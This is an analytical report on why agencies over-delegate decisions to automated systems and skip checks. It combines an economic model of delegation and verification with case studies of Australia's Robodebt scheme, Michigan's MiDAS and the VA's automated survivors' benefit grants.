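# Why organizations hand high-stakes decisions to AI: budgets, deadlines, blame and procurement

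## When delegating a decision is warranted, and why cheap checks are skipped

Public agencies, insurers, courts and companies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, which treatments an insurer pays for, who waits for trial in jail and what goes into a legal filing. Many of these systems save time and work acceptably well. Some have made large-scale errors that a fairly cheap check would have caught, but the organizations running them either skipped the check or arranged the work so that nobody had much reason to do it properly. Incentives explain most of this: what the people in charge of a decision gain when it is right, what a check costs them, and who bears the consequences when the system is wrong.

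An agency deciding whether to pay an unemployment benefit claim has the claimant's form, a few payslips and a record from the last employer. A caseworker can read the file and decide, a computer system can decide alone, or the system can produce a decision that a caseworker compares with the payslips before the letter goes out. The third arrangement easily turns into the second, because the caseworker can keep clicking "approve" without opening the payslips.

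In this example, "AI" may mean a machine-learning model, which has picked up patterns from past claims, or a fixed rule that somebody wrote down, such as a formula for average income. Canada's directive on automated decisions covers everything from "deterministic rules-based systems to advanced AI", according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and it includes systems that only show an officer a score or a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act is narrower. Its recitals leave out systems that run only on rules written by people, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The broad sense is the useful one here, because the caseworker faces the same choice about checking with either kind of system, though the errors differ. A bad fixed rule makes the same mistake on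 every file that fits it, and anyone who can read the rule can find the mistake, while a learned model's errors are harder to predict from the outside.

Delegation means letting an automated system produce a decision, or a recommendation that people normally follow. Verification means checking the system's output against evidence before acting on it, not just glancing at it and finding it plausible. Delegating without verifying can be reasonable. An agency that sends every claim to a caseworker may leave people waiting months for money they need now. A system that is nearly as accurate as the caseworker and costs far less may be the better choice, even if nobody checks its output. Over-delegation is delegating more, or checking less, than would be best given the system's accuracy, the time and money checking takes, and the harm that errors do to everyone affected, including claimants, who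 have no say in how the agency organizes its work.

### Time, budget and blame

Organizations face three kinds of pressure to over-delegate, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Lack of time is the most obvious reason checks are skipped. A caseworker with a backlog and a daily quota may have no time to open the payslips, whatever she thinks of the system. Budget pressure usually affects managers, who see the cost of checking in this year's salaries, while the cost of errors comes later or falls on someone else. Where an agency has promised savings, or a vendor earns a share of them, wrongly withheld money even counts as a success until someone contests it.

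Political scientists speak of blame avoidance when people choose an action because it will be easier to defend if things go wrong. The idea owes much to Weaver (1986), who argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians will therefore sometimes give up discretion they could have used to their own advantage. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, describes a case in which legislators delegated decisions to a fixed rule. American legislators used to vote for increases in social security benefits in election years and take the credit. Then they tied benefits to inflation, so that the increases came automatically. By the time the book was published, programs with such indexing made up more than a third of the federal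 budget. Weaver argues that legislators gave up the credit because they worried even more about blame for unpopular decisions.

In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (2007), Hood, Jennings and colleagues sort methods of avoiding blame into three groups. Officeholders can limit their formal responsibility by giving the job to someone else, adopt procedures that remove discretion, or fall back on excuses and spin. The first two have to be in place before a scandal starts. A decision system bought from an outside vendor provides both. Individual caseworkers and judges get similar protection from blame by following a recommendation.

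It is less clear whether any of this protects anyone. Hood and colleagues followed roughly 100 days of newspaper coverage of two British exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, some 16,700 school-leavers received missing or incomplete results, and in England in 2002, an inquiry led to higher grades for 1,945 candidates. In both countries, separate exam bodies stood between the ministers and the marking. Ministers still admitted both the problem and their responsibility within two to three weeks, and the English education secretary resigned. Hood and colleagues concluded that the findings cast doubt on the idea that delegation shields ministers from criticism over operational failures. These are only two cases, and a caseworker facing a supervisor is in a different position from a minister facing the press, because the supervisor may well accept "I followed the recommendation" as an answer.

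The other difficulty is establishing motive. In *The Blame Game*, Hood finds blame avoidance in organizations' structures and standard routines as well as their public relations, and argues that some of it does good, such as by clarifying who is responsible for what. But Boerbaitz objects, in a review also titled *The Blame Game*, that an official who creates such a structure to escape blame will do the same thing and give the same reasons as one who creates it for efficiency. An agency that buys a decision system may just want faster decisions. Blame avoidance is therefore easier to allege than to prove, and evidence of what people did when the system's recommendation was wrong is more useful than guesses about why somebody bought it.

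Delegating work also does not always transfer responsibility for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) separates the effort needed to verify an AI's output from the degree to which responsibility for it can move to another party, by contract or by professional rule. The paper predicts that where verification takes a lot of effort or responsibility stays with the organization, the organization will keep control of evidence, review and sign-off even if outside software does the rest. This theory is supported by illustrations, not measurements, but it suggests looking for trouble in arrangements where the people who could check the output believe that responsibility has passed to someone else.

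### A model of delegating and checking

Over-delegation can happen without blame, laziness or misplaced trust in machines. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who knows exactly how accurate the AI is and acts rationally, but still delegates in ways that hurt the employer. This differs from explanations based on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against the available evidence.

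The model starts from the probability that a task, here the benefit claim, ends with the right result:

p(d,s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

- d is the probability that the worker hands the claim to the system. At 0 she decides everything by hand, at 1 she delegates everything.
- s is the effort she puts into checking a delegated claim, from 0 to 1.
- p_w is the probability that she gets a claim right when she decides it by hand.
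- p_a is the probability that the system gets it right.
- φ(s), "phi of s", is the probability that a check with effort s exposes an error, if there is one. No effort exposes nothing, and each further bit of effort exposes less than the one before.

Each term is one route to a correct decision. The worker decides by hand and is right, the system decides and is right, or the system is wrong and the worker notices and correctly redoes the claim by hand. The p_w at the end is there because she can also make a mistake when she redoes the claim.

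The worker gains b_W from a right result and loses ℓ_W from a wrong one. The sum b_W + ℓ_W is her private stake in the decision. Her effort counts against this: C_w for deciding a claim by hand, C_v(s) for checking, and C_w again whenever a check finds an error and she has to redo the claim. This last item is the correction cost, which is the work, delay or conflict that follows when a check finds an error. The institution has its own gain b_I and loss ℓ_I, which sum to the institutional stake, and it bears only a fraction ξ ("xi") of the worker's effort. The system's running cost is close enough to zero to ignore.

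Huang and colleagues use a standard set of numbers for illustration. The worker is right 75 percent of the time and the system 65 percent. The worker's gain and loss are 8 and 6, the institution's are 14 and 12, and ξ is 0.3. Checking costs C_v(s) = s, and φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α ("alpha") stands for the worker's skill at spotting the system's errors. Suppose further that deciding a claim by hand costs the worker 3. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are then:

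| How the worker handles the claim | Chance of a right result | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegates, no check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, good checker (α = 1) | about 80% | about 3.9 | about 8.4 |

The first two rows show that unchecked delegation doubles the worker's payoff, because it saves her the whole effort of 3, and reduces the institution's by about a quarter. With these stakes, she prefers unchecked delegation to deciding by hand when the system is right more than about 54 percent of the time, while the institution prefers it only above about 71.5 percent. A system somewhat less accurate than the caseworker can therefore still be worth using without checks, since her time has value. But between the two thresholds, for example at 65 percent accuracy, the worker would delegate the claim and the institution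 would rather she did not.

Checking can close the gap. What the worker gains from a check with effort s is

(1 − p_a)·[(b_W + ℓ_W)·p_w − C_w]·φ(s) − C_v(s)

Checking helps her only if the system is wrong (1 − p_a) and the check exposes the error (φ(s)). The term in square brackets is the value to her of an exposed error. She recovers her private stake if her own second attempt succeeds, and the effort of that attempt is deducted whether or not it does. She then subtracts the effort of checking. A good checker with α = 1 does best with an effort of about 0.65, which exposes about 56 percent of the system's errors, and both she and the institution do better than under either alternative. The institution would do better still at full effort, with a payoff of about 8.9, but the last part of that effort would burden the worker more than it benefits her.

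A worker with α below about 0.19 delegates the decision and does not check it at all, because even the first bit of effort isn't worth it to her. The institution then gets 4.9, down from 6.6 before the system arrived. A slightly better checker, with α between 0.19 and roughly 0.37, does check, but so lightly that the institution still does worse than when workers made the decisions by hand. An agency could see staff in such an office reviewing the system's output and conclude that all is well.

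Because the worker's payoff is linear in d, she does best by either deciding every claim by hand or delegating them all. A small change in skill or workload can therefore move her from one extreme to the other. Huang and colleagues show that a penalty on heavy reliance makes this shift gradual but doesn't remove the conflict of interest behind it.

### Why even a free check can go unused

The usual explanation for a skipped check is that checking was expensive. The model allows a stranger result. Make the check free, so that C_v(s) = 0, and perfect, so that φ(s) = 1. The worker's gain shrinks to

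(1 − p_a)·[(b_W + ℓ_W)·p_w − C_w]

If the private stake times p_w does not exceed the correction cost, her gain from the check is zero or less. This is true even though the check is free and finds every error, because she has to deal with any error it finds.

With the standard numbers the bracket is positive (14 × 0.75 − 3 = 7.5), so she would use such a check. If her private stake drops from 14 to 4 and nothing else changes, the bracket becomes 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. If the whole stake is gain and none of it loss, she gets 2.6 whether she delegates blindly or with a perfect free check. For the institution, the same check raises the payoff from 4.9 to about 11.4 and the share of right results from 65 to about 91 percent.

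Huang and colleagues do not work through this case, which only just falls within their model. They restrict the model to workers for whom doing the job by hand is worth the effort, and with a stake of 4 the payoff from doing so is exactly zero. This seems more like a description of a good deal of office work than a reason to dismiss the result. People decide claims by hand, despite the effort and their small personal interest in any one result, because a supervisor can see undecided claims on a list. Delegation removes that pressure. Once the system has produced an answer, checked and unchecked claims look the same on the list, and only the worker's private stake gives her a reason to open the file.

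Making checks easier therefore sometimes fails to fix the problem. In the example with a stake of 4, it changes nothing, however easy checking becomes, while halving the burden of correcting an error makes the perfect, effortless check worth about 0.5 to the worker. Correcting an error can be much more burdensome than looking at the payslips again, because it may mean reopening a closed file, missing a target, or explaining to a manager why the official system was wrong.

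Another fix is to reward the checking itself. Huang and colleagues add a reward proportional to effort and find that more workers verify. In the original example with a stake of 14, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the α at which a worker starts to check from 0.19 to about 0.15. But the institution must be able to observe the checking, and a click on "approve" is poor evidence of it.

### How the pressures change the numbers

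If a faster caseworker needs effort worth only 1 to decide a claim by hand and has no talent for spotting the system's errors (α = 0), then with the standard stakes she earns 3.5 by hand and 3.1 by delegating. She therefore works by hand, and the institution gets 7.2.

In the model, time pressure is a cap on the effort available per claim. Under the cap of 0.6 that Huang and colleagues use, this worker can decide at most 60 percent of her claims by hand and has to pass the rest to the system. The institution's payoff drops to about 6.3, although nobody's preferences have changed. Training her to trust the system less would achieve nothing, since she already prefers not to use it.

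A false belief does more damage. If she thinks the system is right 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65, she delegates everything and the institution falls to 4.9. The institution also loses if the system actually improves to 70 percent. Delegating then earns her 3.8, so she stops working by hand, and the institution drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Huang and colleagues report the same pattern across a range of workers. A better system can lower the quality of the results because people who cannot check it start delegating to it, even though they were more accurate than the machine.

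The model does not explicitly include blame, but a small change adds it. Suppose the original worker, with hand work at 3 and a stake of 14, is completely covered against blame for the system's errors. She still loses 6 for an error of her own but nothing for one she passes on from the system. Exposing an error is then worth 1.5 to her, down from 7.5, because she no longer loses anything by leaving it in place. She now needs an α of about 0.95 before she checks at all, and even the good checker from the table reduces her effort almost to nothing. Under these assumptions, cover suppresses checking far more than any plausible change in how hard checking is.

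Budget pressure can change which option the institution prefers. In the original example, it prefers deciding claims by hand to unchecked delegation because it has a stake of 26 in each claim. If its stake fell below 9, say because wrongly refused claimants seldom appeal and the institution keeps the money, it would prefer unchecked delegation. The worker would agree, and only the claimant would have a reason to object.

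### What the model leaves out

All these numbers are illustrative. Huang and colleagues chose their standard values to make the thresholds visible, and the variations above build on those values. The only data they use are chest X-ray readings, from which they fit the model to a single clinician and 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14. A difference of two cases proves nothing about clinicians in general, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise only to show how to connect records to the model's quantities.

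The model also has only one worker and one task at a time. It leaves out colleagues who might catch an error later and the gradual loss of skill among people who have stopped deciding by hand. In the main version, everybody knows the system's accuracy, which few real agencies could say of their own software. The worker may miss an error when she checks, but she never rejects a correct answer, as real checkers sometimes do. In the X-ray data, the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI output in 4.9 percent of cases, and Huang and colleagues excluded those cases. Counting such mistakes would make checking less valuable than the example suggests. If the system were much more accurate than its checkers, leaving its output alone could become the better choice.

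For decisions about benefits, medical care or liberty, the model's largest omission is the person affected. The institution represents everything beyond the worker, and its loss from a wrong decision is ℓ_I. In the benefit claim, most of the harm of a wrong refusal falls on the claimant, who belongs to neither the agency nor the vendor. The equations leave out that harm, so an arrangement can be ideal for the institution and still be over-delegation.

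No real agency publishes its α or ξ, but one can usually answer four plainer questions from audits, court records, inquiries and experiments. How accurate was the system compared with the people who would otherwise have decided? What check was available, and how much would it have cost, including correcting errors? Who bore the consequences of the errors? Who gained from not checking?

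## Australia's Robodebt scheme: automated debts and a savings target

Robodebt was a welfare debt scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer system used annual tax records to estimate what people had earned while on benefits, and issued debts to those who seemed to have been overpaid. The system used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and government officials had pointed out the flaw in that rule before Cabinet approved the scheme. Hundreds of thousands of people still received debts based on these estimates, and many of them owed nothing.

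The Department of Social Services made welfare policy, while the Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and ran the scheme. Sums are in Australian dollars.

### How the scheme raised a debt

Australian law ties benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone with no income in a given fortnight can get full support, even after a well-paid job earlier in the year. The tax office, however, held annual totals reported by employers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described how the system turned one into the other:

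1. It compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the system spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.
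4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment. It could add a 10 percent penalty.
5. The department then took the money out of current benefits or demanded repayment. It could also send debt collectors or seize a tax refund.

A hypothetical woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. Australia's financial year starts in July, so the tax office has a single annual income figure for her, $26,000. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She truthfully declares no income for her 13 fortnights on benefits.

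| Each fortnight from January to June | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, and the penalty raises it to $6,435. She was entitled to all of the $6,500 she received, but the government wants nearly all of it back.

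Answering the letter might not help her. She might well confirm her employer's name and the $26,000 figure, because both are correct. The Royal Commission found that people who confirmed such details got no warning that the system would use their answer to raise a debt. Averaging would not have harmed her if her employer had recorded that she left in December, but employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

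The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a former student who had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The system averaged the student's income over the whole year. Uneven income like this is common. In 2014, about 53 percent of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

To disprove a debt, people needed payslips from up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had since gone out of business.

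### The check that already existed

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to open a file. An officer reviewed the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. According to the Royal Commission, the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those most likely to contain large overpayments. Officers also averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, states that this older practice apparently led to few overestimates and few complaints, if any.

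The check worked, but it took a lot of staff time. In November 2014, a Human Services manager wrote in an email that the department could handle about 30,000 of the highest-risk reviews that year. It had mismatched records for 260,000 people from the previous financial year alone. Some of the people in the unopened files had presumably received too much, and it was reasonable to want a faster method. The email described calculating debts from tax data "without verification from employers". Officers would still review the highest-risk cases by the old method, so the people against whom the department had the least evidence would get the weakest check. Software could instead have helped officers choose files or let people upload payslips.

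### Why the savings depended on dropping it

A policy brief from the Australian National University (ANU), *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, explains why a department would want so many reviews. Every year, the central budget departments required other departments to find savings and offset any new spending. Social Services and Human Services each had to find their own savings. A department that only delivers services cannot make benefits less generous, so it can either work more efficiently or enforce the rules more strictly. Governments had introduced new enforcement measures almost every year for decades, and an automated debt system offered both stricter enforcement and greater efficiency.

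Emails published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission show that officials were thinking in these terms from early on. In November 2014, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for payment integrity, suggested that the department could use the measure as an offset because it would probably save close to $1 billion over four years. By January 2015, a draft brief for ministers proposed 866,857 reviews with gross savings of $1.2 billion, and noted that this would more than cover the cost of all its other proposals. The May 2015 budget included a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

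These figures imply savings of about $1,400 per review. At 30,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed almost 29 years to review 866,857 files, and the plan allowed four. Even if they had ignored every new mismatch, they could have reviewed only 120,000 files in that time, saving about $166 million at the same average. The department could have asked for several times as many officers, but their salaries would then have appeared in the budget next to the savings. Without the employer check, the number of reviews no longer depended on the number of officers.

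The average of $1,400 was doubtful. The Royal Commission pointed out that officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files for each of those years and had probably recovered most of the money there was to find. A mismatch also did not necessarily mean that anyone had been overpaid.

Averaging made the savings estimates look even better. When Human Services staff tried the method on records from 2010–11, it produced a debt in 94 percent of cases, and according to another internal document, averaging increased debts by about 13 percent. Either figure could have prompted someone to compare a few hundred of these debts with payslips, but in a savings estimate, finding more and larger debts looks like an improvement.

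The savings also depended on recipients not contacting the department's staff. The Royal Commission found that Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that recipients would have to respond online. The work of checking shifted to the recipients.

### What officials knew, and how they explained it

Human Services presented the idea to Social Services in October 2014. Two Social Services officials thought it was a bad idea but did not tell Human Services so at the time. One later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found it laughable, and the other said it was so bad that it had made them want to swear.

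On November 7, David Mason, a policy adviser at Social Services, wrote that averaging did not accord with the law, that the resulting debts could be wrong, and that the department could hardly defend them in a tribunal when it had the power to ask employers for the information. In December, the department's lawyers advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in January.

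In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a brief that still said the measure would need a change in the law. He signed it on February 20 and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By March 3, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was required. It promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25.

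The Royal Commission considered it not credible that anyone closely involved could have believed officials had dropped averaging in those weeks, because the number of reviews was the same and the expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. A law to permit averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively and would have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

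The Royal Commission blamed much of this on pressure from above. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commission said public servants went to great lengths to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her concerns but felt he had no time to wait.

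Human Services officials had a partly reasonable case for the scheme. They read one section of the Social Security Act as allowing averaging, so they thought only departmental policy stood in the way. In January 2015, Ryman drafted a reply to Social Services. He wrote that recipients could supply their fortnightly income, and the system would average only if they did not. The department already averaged when an employer had closed or did not answer, he added, and automation would reduce administrative errors while everyone kept the right to a review. "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" he asked two colleagues. Collins replied that she didn't think there was any. She later told the Royal Commission that the consensus in discussions with the department's lawyers had been that wrong debts were an existing risk and that reviews and appeals dealt with it.

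This defense is weak because the new system changed what counted as a last resort. Officers used to average a person's income when nobody could find out what the person had earned. The new system did so when the person had not replied to a letter, even if one call to the employer would have answered the question. Appeals were a poor substitute for that call because they help only people who know that a debt is wrong and have the means to contest it, and the debt notices did not explain how the system had calculated the amount.

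Ministers defended the scheme as a way of recovering taxpayers' money and maintained that the method had not changed. Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging as established practice when a recipient did not respond. The Commission found this evidence untrue.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law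 defines it. The Commission applied the civil standard of proof. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

Both inquiries emphasize what particular people did, while ANU presents Robodebt as the product of 30 years of budget pressure rather than a one-off or an error of judgment. These explanations are largely compatible. The budget process explains why officials looked for another compliance measure and why this one was so attractive. It cannot explain the misleading Cabinet submission. Nor can it alone explain full automation, from the calculation to the debt notice, which ANU notes was new. Under the same pressure over the previous three decades, people had still made the decisions in data-matching.

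### Why the errors did not stop it

The first clear warning came from the department's own pilots in 2015, in which only about 40 percent of people made contact. The Royal Commission noted that, at full scale, about 60 percent of reviews could therefore be expected to end in a probably inaccurate debt. Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

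Managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the amount saved, and 2016 was a success by both measures. Their briefings to the minister left out staff concerns. One Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. According to a summary of the worker's account, officers were not allowed to compare the system's results with evidence that people or their employers had already provided. If so, the department was ruling out an easy check, since it already had the documents. The minister's office dismissed the claims as incorrect, but Human Services introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation of some of them.

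Correcting an error in such a scheme costs far more than redoing a single file, because if averaging could not prove one debt, it could not prove any of the others, and the promised savings would be lost. This may explain how the departments handled challenges to averaging. When members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because averaging did not prove them, Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people noticed. In 2018, a law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had it finalized. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on the method.

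Outside scrutiny had failed in 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman new internal advice supporting averaging and, when pressed, a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited this finding against critics for the next two years. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, and the Federal Court declared in a second case, Amato, that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

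### What it cost

*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. According to the Royal Commission, about 381,000 of them had paid money back, and the government refunded $746 million. It wrote off debts totaling $1.751 billion. These figures do not give an error rate for averaging, because the government cancelled every debt that relied on it wholly or partly. Some people whose debts were cancelled had probably been overpaid, but the number is unknown because nobody checked their payslips.

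The scheme cost the government more than it saved. Its successive versions were supposed to save $4.7 billion but saved only $406 million, as AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reported. The government spent about $971 million on running the scheme and winding it back, and the Royal Commission calculated a net cost of $565 million. Some of the spending went on labor that automation was supposed to replace, because Human Services had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries after the online system failed.

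The government settled a class action in November 2020 for $112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. More than half of the recipients got less than $300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and lawyers successfully appealed it. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further $548.5 million, including $475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history and put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In September 2026, parliament passed a bill to stop Centrelink from counting the payments in income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*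 (2026).

By any of these measures, the government delegated far more than the accuracy of averaging justified, but it didn't face the costs until years after the 2015 budget. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations cover the budget stage. Under these, departments should document the assumptions behind a savings estimate and give them to the finance department for testing, and proposals should state whether they need a change in the law. These rules would have exposed the problems with the 2015 proposal. ANU considers them insufficient because they leave the annual demand for savings in place. The Royal Commission also asked for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions.

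### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan ran a similar system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), from October 2013 to August 2015. It used fixed rules to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and one rule spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. People it flagged received an online questionnaire, often in an account they no longer used, and if they did not answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The state then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. According to press reports, the fund that held the penalties grew more than tenfold. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could sue the state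 for damages, and the state agreed later that year to pay US$20 million. False accusations brought in money for as long as people failed to contest them, though the fund's growth does not prove that anyone designed MiDAS to collect penalties.

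## US veterans' benefits: faster decisions and a weaker checklist

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses an automated system to grant monthly payments to the families of dead veterans, often without any employee looking at the claim. Like Robodebt, the system follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning, but it gives people money instead of demanding it. Most of its grants appear to have been right. But VA checked them against a shorter list of requirements than it used for staff decisions, and for years it sent out decisions and letters that lacked legally required information.

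### How the system grants a claim

The payment, called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, goes to surviving spouses, children or parents, mainly when a veteran has died of an injury or illness connected to military service. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), a part of VA, handles the claims. Software extracts data from the application and the death certificate and applies rules that VBA staff have written. If the claim meets all of them, the software writes the decision, authorizes the payment and produces the letter to the family. The software cannot refuse a claim, and any it cannot grant goes to staff in Philadelphia, who gather evidence and decide it by hand.

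A related system for burial benefits could refuse claims, and its errors left families without money they were owed. *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), a review by VA's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG), covers about 12,500 burial claims with a funeral bill on file. The system processed 90 percent of burial allowances correctly. In January 2023, a law extended the allowance for transporting a veteran's remains, but the system had no rule for sending those requests to staff and wrongly refused about 4,000 of them. VA later paid these, but OIG estimated that VA had underpaid another 2,000 families by a total of $1.9 million.

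Families benefit from faster decisions. VA reported that burial claims took 75 days in 2019 and 38 days by June 2023, after automation had begun, and that the number waiting fell from about 37,000 to about 10,000. VA OIG did not verify these figures. In May 2025, VA said improvements to its automation had helped staff process more than 1,000 survivors' compensation payments or adjustments a day. A widow who has just lost most of her household's income has good reason to prefer a quick approval to a carefully worded one months later.

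### What the Inspector General found

VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 30, 2026) covers an estimated 8,100 automated grants of survivors' compensation from September 2023 to August 2024. Reviewers examined 80 grants for deaths involving high blood pressure and 80 for deaths from all other causes. They sampled the high blood pressure cases separately because early tests had suggested a higher risk of mistakes there. Those cases made up only about 12 percent of all the grants, so the reviewers gave them less weight in the overall estimates.

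| Problem | Sampled grants affected (of 160) | Estimate for all 8,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence properly | 160 | at least 8,000 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | at least 7,900 |
| Letter omits findings in the family's favor | 145 | at least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet is in the wrong order | 134 | about 6,500 |
| Payment is wrong | 9 | at least 190 |

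VA OIG found at least one legal or procedural defect in nearly all of the grants, but it also found that the available evidence supported most of them. Some news coverage made these results sound much worse. The headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) suggests that nearly every family got the wrong outcome.

The number of wrong payments is much less certain. VA OIG cautiously reported that at least 2 percent of grants had payment errors, worth at least $2.7 million. The best estimate from the same sample is about 420 grants, or 5 percent, and $6.7 million, but it rests on nine cases, too few for a precise figure. The errors include underpayments, such as failing to pay extra to a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver.

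In one case, VA had accepted a veteran's high blood pressure as connected to military service, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition that affects the lungs. The system still granted the claim, approving $22,692 within two days (Nieberg, 2026, *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*). Linking the two conditions would have required a medical opinion, so the claim should have gone to a person.

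The paperwork defects vary in importance. The order of an internal summary sheet makes no difference to survivors. VA dropped the requirement for a long explanation in March 2025, after VA OIG presented its findings, and staff said that human claims processors had often ignored it too. VA's missing findings matter more, because once VA accepts that a death was connected to military service, or that the claimant is an eligible spouse, later decision-makers are generally bound by that finding. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer interviewed by Public Radio East, warned that VA may try to end benefits it granted by mistake, and that families have only a limited time to request a hearing. These families need to know which facts VA has already accepted.

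### Two checklists for the same rules

VBA's procedures manual applies equally to human and automated decisions, as an official in charge of policy confirmed to VA OIG. But the Pension and Fiduciary Service, the part of VBA that runs survivors' programs, had a different quality checklist for each. Reviewers of a human decision checked whether it summarized the evidence completely, whether staff had researched the claim properly and whether the overall decision was appropriate. For an automated decision, they mainly checked whether the software had misread data, departed from its rules or decided the claim wrongly because of a defect. They did not have to check that the letter included the favorable findings or compare its list of evidence with the file. A letter template that lacked a required part could therefore pass every review, because the software was following its rules.

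VA defended the difference in its reply to VA OIG, arguing that the checklist for human decisions is designed to catch variation between people, which does not exist in a system that follows fixed rules. This is a good reason to check fewer files, but not fewer requirements, because a mistake in a rule affects every file the rule applies to. All 160 sampled decisions had an inadequate list of evidence, so a reviewer with the full checklist could have found the problem in the first one.

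The argument would be even weaker for software that does not follow fixed rules. VA expects generative AI to be able to make preliminary decisions on disability claims, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

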